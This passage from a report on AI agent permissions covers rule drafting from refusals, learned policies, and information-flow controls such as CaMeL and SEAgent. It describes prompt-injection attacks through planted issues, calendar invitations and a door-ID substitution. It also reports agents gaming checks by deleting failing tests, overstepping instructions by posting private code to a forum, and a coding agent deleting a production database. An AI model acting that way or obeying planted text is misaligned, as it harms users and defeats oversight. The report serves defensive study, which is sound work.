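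Removing a rule may not remove the access it granted. *AC4A* (2026), which presents a permission system for agents, describes two overlapping calendar permissions. If the user deletes one, the other may still cover the same dates, and the user has to notice this. After a rule expires, the company should therefore test whether the policy refuses the action it allowed.

The agent can also influence its own rules, because retrying a refused call ten times produces ten log entries, whether or not the agent is under attack. Counting tasks instead of attempts prevents this, as long as the agent can't create tasks by starting sub-agents. An outsider could still plant the same instruction in several repositories, wait for three different engineers' agents to read it, and pass the three-task test. Only checking the record of where the content came from would exclude those attempts.

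### Watching without blocking

A company can avoid some of these problems by letting the agent act and recording what the policy would have refused. In this observe-only mode, the build fix runs to the end and the log shows all three missing permissions at once. But the policy no longer blocks anything, so in the example of 50 denials, the agent would have read the secrets all five times.

Noyan compares enforcing the permission classifier's predictions with only observing them. Under enforcement, tasks that lack a needed permission stall or fail. Under observation, all tasks run, and a wrong prediction only produces a misleading log entry. The log can then go to a system that looks for suspicious behaviour, but by then the agent has already acted.

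Observing an agent is most useful where it can't do much damage, such as in a test environment with copied repositories and fake secrets. But agents may behave differently there, because the copies lack recent bug reports and comments from strangers.

The company can also test a new policy in observe-only mode while still enforcing the old one. This is especially useful for removing permissions. For example, before taking away write access that looks unused, the company can log for a month which actions the stricter policy would have refused.

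### How SELinux and AppArmor draft rules

Linux administrators have drafted rules from refusals for many years. SELinux, a security system in the Linux kernel, gives every process and file a label and refuses any access that its policy doesn't explicitly allow. Its tool audit2allow reads the refusals and prints the rules that would have permitted them. If a web server fails to read a page in somebody's home directory, for instance, the tool may produce this:

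```
allow httpd_t user_home_t:file read;
```

The administrator wanted the server to read one page, but the rule applies to a label, so it covers every ordinary file with that label in every user's home directory. As with the 300 repositories, this is more access than the task needs. The tool's manual warns that its suggestions can be broad and that defining a new, narrower label is often better.

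A denial may come from a wrong file label rather than a missing rule. Files often keep their old label when somebody moves them, and the right fix is to correct the label. An administrator who runs audit2allow without checking gets a permanent rule for a labeling mistake.

SELinux's policy language also has a "dontaudit" rule, which keeps a refusal out of the log. Policy writers use it to reduce noise, because programs routinely attempt things they don't need and carry on normally when refused. But these rules can also hide a refusal that matters, so administrators sometimes have to switch them off while looking for a fault.

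AppArmor, a similar system, uses file paths instead of labels. Its tool aa-logprof reads the log and prompts the administrator about each event that the program's profile doesn't cover. She can allow the exact path or choose "Glob", which replaces the last part of the path with a wildcard. Choosing it again widens the rule further. This makes rules easy to widen, but the administrator sees each step and decides when to stop.

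Both systems have an observe-only mode, called permissive in SELinux and complain in AppArmor, and their tools can also draft rules from what is logged in that mode. SELinux can apply this mode to one kind of process while enforcing the policy for everything else. A company could likewise observe one new agent for a week while enforcing the policy for the rest.

### Learning from permitted actions

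Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Identity and Access Management (IAM) Access Analyzer, which can read up to 90 days of an account's activity log and generate a policy containing the actions that a role used. The policy often has placeholders for resources, so somebody still has to fill in which storage folder or database each action applies to. A separate function reports unused permissions.

This method is good at shrinking a role that is too broad. If Maya's agent began with write access to everything and only ever pushed to the shop repository, the activity log would show that. However, the log doesn't mark which actions were misuse, so an action that an attacker caused during those 90 days looks like one the agent needs. The 90-day limit also means that the generated policy may lack the permissions for a yearly job.

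Academic work on policy mining, which means inferring access rules from records, has produced the clearest way to score such policies. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, used 4.7 million AWS log events to generate attribute rules automatically. They judged a policy by two errors, over-privilege and under-privilege, and let an administrator choose how to balance them. If G is the set of permissions a policy grants and U is the set that people go on to use, the errors in simplified form are

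over-grant rate = |G \ U| ÷ |G|

under-grant rate = |U \ G| ÷ |U|

where G \ U means the permissions in G that are not in U. Suppose agents at Maya's company later read the build scripts and no other repository. The narrow rule then scores zero on both errors. The rule for all 300 repositories also has an under-grant rate of zero, but its over-grant rate is 299 ÷ 300, or 99.7%.

The second set has to come from a later period than the log that produced the rules. Otherwise, a policy that just copied the log would get a perfect score. Even with a later set, use is an imperfect measure of need, because the unused emergency permission counts as excess and an attacker's successful read counts as a legitimate need.

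### AgentGuardian's staged runs

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTGUARDIAN*, apply this approach to AI agents. Users first run the agent on ordinary requests during a staging period, in which AgentGuardian records every tool call. It then learns three kinds of limit:

- The order of the tools. If the agent always listed a folder before reading a file, the policy requires that order.
- The inputs of each tool. The system groups similar inputs and turns each group into a text pattern, with a language model merging the patterns at the end.
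- Numerical ranges, such as the length of the input, the processing time and the hours of the day.

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications, a research assistant that summarises files and a support agent that diagnoses computer faults. For each one, it learned from 60 ordinary runs and was then tested on 40 new ordinary runs and ten that broke the rules.

AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 bad runs and wrongly refused 8 of the 80 ordinary ones. It also flagged six other ordinary runs in which the agent's model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools. Abaev and colleagues count these six separately because the agent was at fault, which is fair, but for users, 14 of 80 legitimate requests (17.5%) failed.

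The test of bad runs was small, and some of its cases were easy. With two misses in 20 runs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Some of the "malicious" inputs for the research assistant were closer to typing errors, such as an email address with two @ signs. The support agent got more realistic attacks, such as a complaint about a slow computer that included a command to list every user on the network. Both misses were in the support agent's runs.

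The learned rules also reflect accidents of the staging period. In the paper's example, the research agent may read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, apparently because nobody ran it later. The same rule is supposed to restrict the agent to certain text files in two folders, one about cars and one about AI. But the printed pattern also has a third alternative that accepts any path without spaces, so it would match a text file in a folder called "payroll". An owner who read only the description would approve a much broader rule than she intended.

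Patterns learned from ten runs matched practically any input, while those learned from 60 were far more restrictive. Sixty runs are easy to collect for an agent that does one job, but Maya's coding agent does many and would need a sample of runs for each.

A learned policy also depends on the agent it learned from. When Abaev and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o mini, 37 ordinary runs went wrong because of the model's own errors, up from six. They found that such errors enter the recorded runs and lead to worse policies. They also assume that nobody misleads the agent during staging, and suggest removing rare inputs or having staff review them. If a planted issue got through, the policy would treat the attack as normal work.

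### Turning one approval into a rule

Approvals are better evidence than refusals in one respect, because a person has looked at the action and accepted it. But an approval also covers only one case, so the system must again decide how far to extend it. Yan suggests that the system look for patterns in repeated answers. If a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could offer a rule for that recipient and still ask about new ones.

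Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system that extends approvals in controlled steps. ConLeash sits between the agent and its MCP servers and describes every tool call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (read, write, delete or run something). An earlier approval covers a new call only if all four properties fall within it:

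φ ⊑ φ′ exactly when l_i ⊑ l_i′, l_o ⊑ l_o′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊆ E′

Here φ is the new call and φ′ is the approved rule. l_i is the source, l_o is the destination, τ is the sensitivity, E is the effects, and ⊑ means "is no broader than".

Suppose a user lets the agent search a project's sales folder for prices, and the agent later uses the same tool to search the whole home directory. An ordinary "Always Allow" would allow the second search because the tool is the same. ConLeash detects that the search covers a broader area and prompts the user again, with options such as allowing access to this file, this folder or the whole project. The user's choice becomes the new rule. Users can also state prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files outside the project to external recipients, and no later approval overrides them.

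Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. "Always Allow" caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison makes auto mode look worse than it is, because auto mode checks for dangerous actions and doesn't track what the user approved before. They also labelled the 291 calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so the result shows that ConLeash applies its definition consistently, but not that the calls were harmful. Asking the user about each of the 278 calls would have meant an average of about 5.6 prompts per session.

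In a study with 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Those lasting permissions were all limited in scope, and they let 41.9% of tool calls proceed without another prompt. People seem willing to make rules when offered a sensible scope, which is encouraging, but the results don't show that they chose the right scope.

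The system uses a language model to assign the four properties. Each call takes nearly five seconds, and the model's mistakes cause missed or unnecessary prompts. The rules also can't express time limits such as "allow for today", so an expiry date would need a separate mechanism.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs for a permission assistant in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. User input strengthened privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the effort, but no design was best in every setting. The paper's introduction shows why it is hard to generalise from one approval to a rule. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and the agent can't tell whether the sender is a relative. If the user approves, a rule that lets the agent answer this sender is reasonable, but one that lets it answer anyone who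 asks about the reunion would defeat the purpose of asking the user. Yan's account of the *Janus* tests supports the same conclusion.

The methods differ mainly in what they learn from, and their error figures measure different things.

| Method | Learns from | Error measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| audit2allow | refusals, or would-be refusals in observe-only mode | none; the administrator judges |
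| AppArmor's log tools | the same | none; the administrator judges |
| IAM Access Analyzer | recorded activity | none in the generated policy; the owner reviews it |
| Sanders and Yue's policy mining | recorded activity | over-privilege and under-privilege |
| AgentGuardian | permitted actions in staged runs | bad runs accepted (10%) and ordinary runs refused (10%) |
| ConLeash | the user's approvals | crossings caught in real sessions (95.5%) |

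None of these measures tests the full procedure on agents, from a log of refusals to a rule an owner has accepted. A proper test would include some attacks among the refused requests and count the over-grants and under-grants left after several rounds of suggestions.

### Saved approvals and hand-written rules

Current agent products mostly save an approval as a rule without analysing any log. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined how eight agents store approvals and found that they keep different parts of the action the user saw. Goose, for example, stores the tool's identity in a settings file, so a user who approved one command in one folder may have approved the tool in general. Li and colleagues describe the opposite fault in command-line agents that save the exact command, so a slightly different one triggers a new prompt.

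The closest example for refusals is AC4A, a research system. When it refuses an action, its dashboard shows the user exactly which access is still missing, so that she can add it and retry. This is useful for a single task, but it presents the missing permission as the problem without first checking whether the refusal was right.

Many users write rules themselves instead of waiting for suggestions. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It adds that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as "python:*". An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows every Python command allows almost anything, including deleting files.

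Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that was close to unlimited. Otherwise, about half did. Either way, hand-written rules are a poor way to achieve least privilege, and the share of users with them was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic published the figures to promote auto mode, which suspends such broad rules until the user switches to another mode.

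These users probably got tired of prompts and chose the shortest pattern that stopped them. A suggestion tool could therefore improve on their current rules without being perfect. If Maya's agent has run the same test script 40 times, the tool could suggest a rule for that script in that repository, which would stop those prompts as well as "python:*" does.

Even that rule allows more than it appears to if the agent can edit the script, because the agent could put a different program in the file and run it under the approved name. The suggestion should therefore name a script that the agent has no permission to change.

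## What can correct permissions not prevent?

Suppose Maya's agent holds only the permissions its task needs, the enforcement point checks every call, and nobody approves a request they should have refused. The agent can still misuse a permission the task needs. It can also do harm through a long series of actions that are each harmless on their own, or read data under one permission and send it out under another.

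### Misusing a permission the task needs

The agent has to push code to a new branch to fix the build. The same permission lets it push a good fix, a change that deletes the failing test, or code with a security hole. An access rule can't allow the first and block the others, because all three are the same operation on the same repository. The company could forbid changes to test files, but then the agent couldn't fix builds that fail because a test is out of date.

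Deleting the test would be reward hacking, in which a system meets its measure of success while defeating the purpose of that measure. Surapani and colleagues note that no credential check detects this. The company has to examine the change itself, through code review or a reviewing model.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep an instruction when no access control stops them. Its 286 tasks are built from 44 documented cases. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

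Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. The rate was 23.5% under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious instructions, so stopping prompt injection would leave much of the problem. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

The rate of harm in a well-run system with correct permissions is probably lower than these figures. A read-only grant would have prevented the forum post, for example, and the researchers deliberately pressured the agents.

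Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference may exist only because cautious agents ask more questions. The simulated user also refused every out-of-scope proposal, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved many such proposals.

### Harm that builds up from permitted actions

Permitted actions can be harmful in combination or when repeated many times. Abaev and colleagues describe an attacker who gets an agent to export sensitive data to a temporary file and then email the file. And if Maya's agent is allowed to close an issue, it can close 400 of them one at a time.

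A counter can deal with the 400 issues, for instance by stopping the agent after 20. It is much harder to limit what an agent can work out from the things it reads. An agent with access to tickets, code changes and calendars might deduce the date of an unannounced product launch, even though none of them states it.

Databases have long had a version of this problem. Suppose a company publishes only average salaries. If ten people earn an average of £50,000, and the average without one of them is £49,000, that person earns (10 × 50,000) − (9 × 49,000) = £59,000. Database designers can check combinations of queries or add random noise to the answers. Surapani and colleagues say that these methods don't transfer directly to agents, which combine different kinds of text from changing sources.

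They stress this gap because they found no solution in the literature they reviewed. When they compared ten families of security mechanism with seven requirements for agent authorisation, limits on accumulated use were the only requirement that no family met more than partially. The ratings are their own judgements of published work, but their reasoning is convincing. An ordinary check evaluates one call, while a useful limit must compare everything the agent has done with what the task called for. For example, reading 30 source files is normal for a build fix but suspicious for an issue summary.

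The budget in elastic least privilege partly provides such a limit, but it counts only minutes of access, so reading a file full of trade secrets uses as much of the budget as reading an empty file for the same time.

Harm can also build up across several agents. The company's nightly agent can write labels on issues, and Maya's coding agent reads issues and can change code. A manipulated labelling agent could therefore influence the code without having permission to touch it. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes mapping such connections before deployment. The method measures how far apart two actions are in the company's structure:

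d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F rises from 1 to 2 as sensitivity increases. When F is 1, resources in different divisions are 0.5 apart, and resources that share a division but no smaller unit are 0.125 apart.

The map has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, as long as their permissions span at least a distance set by the company. An owner can then look for chains of arrows that reviewing permissions one at a time would miss. The method is theoretical and has no test results, and an arrow shows only that one agent could influence another.

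### Following the data

Suppose Maya asks her agent to fix a customer's bug and reply on the public issue. The agent needs permission to read private code and to post a public comment, and neither permission stops it from pasting the code into the comment.

Information-flow control addresses this by tracking where information came from and restricting where it can go. *SPA* (2026) describes tracking two properties, confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality is how secret the information is, and secret information must not reach people who aren't cleared for it. Integrity is how far the information can be trusted, and untrusted information must not influence actions that require trusted input.

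In a simple version, each source has a confidentiality level C and an integrity level I. The agent's session takes the highest C and the lowest I of everything it has read:

C = max(C₁, …, Cₙ) and I = min(I₁, …, Iₙ)

Let private code have C = 1 and public text C = 0, and let colleagues' text have I = 1 and strangers' text I = 0. After reading the code and the customer's issue, the session has C = 1 and I = 0. It can't post publicly, because a public page accepts only C = 0. If pushing code requires I = 1, it can't push either. The system doesn't need to recognise a malicious instruction to block the leak, so these rules would have stopped the public-repository injection. (Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a rougher version of the same idea.)

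They also block everything Maya asked for. The session's levels can only get worse as the agent reads more, so one stranger's comment can stop useful work for the rest of the task. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by having a temporary branch of the agent read the untrusted text. The branch can return only an answer of a fixed form, and the system discards the branch afterwards. For Maya, the answer might be the version number in which the bug appeared. That number could be false, but it is too short to contain a paragraph of instructions.

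The developers saw no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. Usefulness ranged from 64.2% to 91%, so the restrictions may still substantially hinder some work.

Another approach tracks each value separately instead of the whole session. In CaMeL, every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has rules about which values it accepts. *SPA* points out that this protection depends on people writing correct and complete rules for every tool.

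In one attack on CaMeL, a homeowner asked an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that substituted another ID. CaMeL had fixed the order of the tool calls in advance, but the agent still gave the attacker access. A rule about where door IDs may come from might have prevented this.

Values are also difficult to track through a language model. Cai and Wen (2026) observe in *Ghost in the Agent* that information can pass through a paraphrase, influence a decision without being copied, or return in a later session through the agent's memory. Tools that track data through ordinary programs weren't designed for any of these cases. Assuming that each output depends on everything the agent has read misses less, but causes the excessive blocking described above.

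### How SEAgent tracks flows

The CaMeL attack comes from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper also presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, where a central policy binds every agent regardless of what the agent decides.

SEAgent gives each tool five attributes. Two of Maya's tools might have these values:

| Attribute | Possible values | Read issues | Push to a branch |
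| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | local, external, physical | external | external |
| Action | read, write, execute | read | write |
| Sensitivity | low, moderate, high | low | moderate |
| Integrity of the result | trusted, unfiltered | unfiltered | trusted |
| Privacy of the result | general, personal | general | general |

Agents have an integrity value too, and databases that agents search have values for both integrity and privacy. SEAgent then works as follows:

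1. When a user makes a request, it starts a graph with an arrow from the user to the agent.
2. Each tool call adds an arrow from the agent to the tool, and each result adds one back. Messages between agents and results from databases also add arrows.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent looks for a path in the graph that matches a rule.
4. The matching rule blocks the call, allows it or asks the user.

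One SEAgent rule blocks any path from an external tool with unfiltered results to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. If Maya's agent reads an issue and then tries to push code, the rule blocks the push. Similar rules cover unverified databases and untrusted agents.

SEAgent clears both the agent's context and the graph after each request. If it kept both, an old web search would make every later action look suspicious. If it cleared only the graph, a planted instruction could remain in the context with no record of its source. A language model selects which earlier items to bring back, and each returns to the graph with its original source.

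SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so a route nobody thought of stays open. For example, one rule stops highly sensitive personal data from leaving through the email tool but does not cover other routes. When a rule requires asking the user, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the general rules.

### SEAgent's results

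Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that separates tools from one another. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attacks | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: planted text triggers a harmful action | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: planted text steals data | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
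| InjecAgent, extended: poisoned database | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |

The zeros are less surprising than they look, because the researchers wrote rules for these kinds of attack and labelled the benchmarks' tools, so any correctly labelled attack of these kinds matches a rule. A wrong label could let an attack through. When a language model and people independently labelled 80 tools, they agreed well overall but less well on sensitivity. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, which would have exempted it from the main rule, while people rated it as moderate.

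There is less evidence on systems of several agents. The SEAgent paper works through only one attack on such a system, in which a web search agent from an unverified source asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocks the call because the path begins with an untrusted agent. SEAgent's design also assumes that agents overstep only when they are attacked, which the results of Zhang and colleagues contradict.

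To measure false positives, Ji and colleagues used 214 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent wrongly flagged none of the tasks with one or two tools and two (5.1%) of those with three or more. Both flagged tasks read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anybody can edit Wikipedia, so this would again let untrusted text influence the actions that the rule protects.

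Maya would probably see many more false positives, because fixing a customer-reported bug nearly always means reading outside text and then changing code.

Checking the rules took less than 6 milliseconds on average. Switching on the memory component reduced correct tool use across API-Bank from 73.0% to 68.3%, and in two-tool tasks from 74.4% to 50.0%. It also increased the time for a one-tool test from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds. In longer conversations between several agents, SEAgent used 32% to 39% less text than the baseline because it carried less history forward. But those tests ran without the security rules, so they don't measure false positives.

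### Where the check sits

A flow rule works only if the enforcement point can see the flow. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this by tracing a refused call on paper:

1. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the assistant receives permission to read that week's calendar.
2. It reads the invitations. One contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and the system labels this text as untrusted.
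3. The assistant tries to read the salary from the personnel system. The enforcement point refuses, because the task doesn't cover that system and the idea came from untrusted text.
4. The assistant tries to email the outside address, and the enforcement point refuses again.
5. The system records the refusals, and the user can confirm them or allow a narrower action.

Here the task grant alone would have been enough, because it didn't include the personnel system or email. If the user had asked the assistant to email the summary to a client, the assistant would have needed permission to send outside email, and the outcome would have depended on where the check took place.

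| Place of the check | What it sees | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beside the model | the proposed tool and recipient | where the address came from, and calls by another route |
| Around the email tool | the recipient | whether the user or an invitation supplied the address |
| At a gateway to the email service | a valid token and an outside recipient | the task, unless the token describes it |
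| In the software that runs the whole task | the request, the steps and the source of each text | calls that bypass this software |
| In the email service | the account and the message | usually the task and the chain of agents |

A check near the model has more context about the task than one near the resource, but it is easier to bypass. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several layers. Reasoning about a task's scope and sources may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call. At 100 milliseconds each, 200 calls would add 20 seconds, so it makes sense to run the full check only for risky actions.

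### Clicks without a stable meaning

All of these checks rely on the agent calling tools with names such as "send email". An agent that uses a browser the way a person does sends clicks and keystrokes instead. A click that posts a comment may delete a repository after the page layout changes, so a rule can't usefully allow or forbid a click at that point on the screen. Forbidding all clicks would make the agent useless.

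Christodorescu and colleagues describe this as a gap between the level at which the agent acts and the level at which a policy makes sense. *ceLLMate* (2025) closes part of the gap by checking the web requests the browser sends. The browser sends a request to add a comment no matter how the agent presses the "Comment" button. The website's developers supply a map from requests to named actions. Within a browser session reserved for the agent, the system blocks any request the policy doesn't allow.

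This requires someone to make an accurate map for each site and update it when the site changes. It also doesn't help with a desktop program that changes local files without sending a web request. Where a service offers defined tools, a company that wants narrow permissions should prefer them to a browser.

### Isolation, monitoring and undo

In 2026, agents reached outside systems without authorisation, which shows that access rules depend on isolation and on the target's own controls.

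Isolation limits what an agent can reach if it bypasses the enforcement point or finds a credential it shouldn't have. Maya's agent could run in a container that can connect only to the company's code host and build service. If it found a forgotten payroll password, it couldn't use it, because it couldn't connect to the payroll system. But isolation doesn't control what the agent does within the services it is allowed to reach, so it wouldn't stop a bad code change.

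Monitoring software can compare an agent's behaviour across a whole task with its usual behaviour, including the sequence of its calls, how much it reads and where it sends data. This is currently the main way to notice harm that builds up from permitted actions. It works best when an alert can pause the agent, since a report the next morning may come too late. Monitoring will also raise false alarms about unusual but legitimate work, and it may miss harm that resembles normal work.

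Making actions reversible reduces the damage when other controls fail. The agent can push to a branch instead of changing the main code, and a deletion can move data to a store where it stays for 30 days. The agent must not be able to destroy the means of recovery. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. The permissions were incorrect in this case, because the agent's token had much broader access than its purpose required. But according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the database and were lost with it, and the newest surviving copy was months old. A separate backup that the agent had no credential for would have made the loss temporary.

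Backups can't reverse a leak, because nobody can make an outsider forget what an agent has published. The company has to protect private data beforehand, with controls such as flow rules, a short list of permitted destinations, or keeping the data away from the agent.
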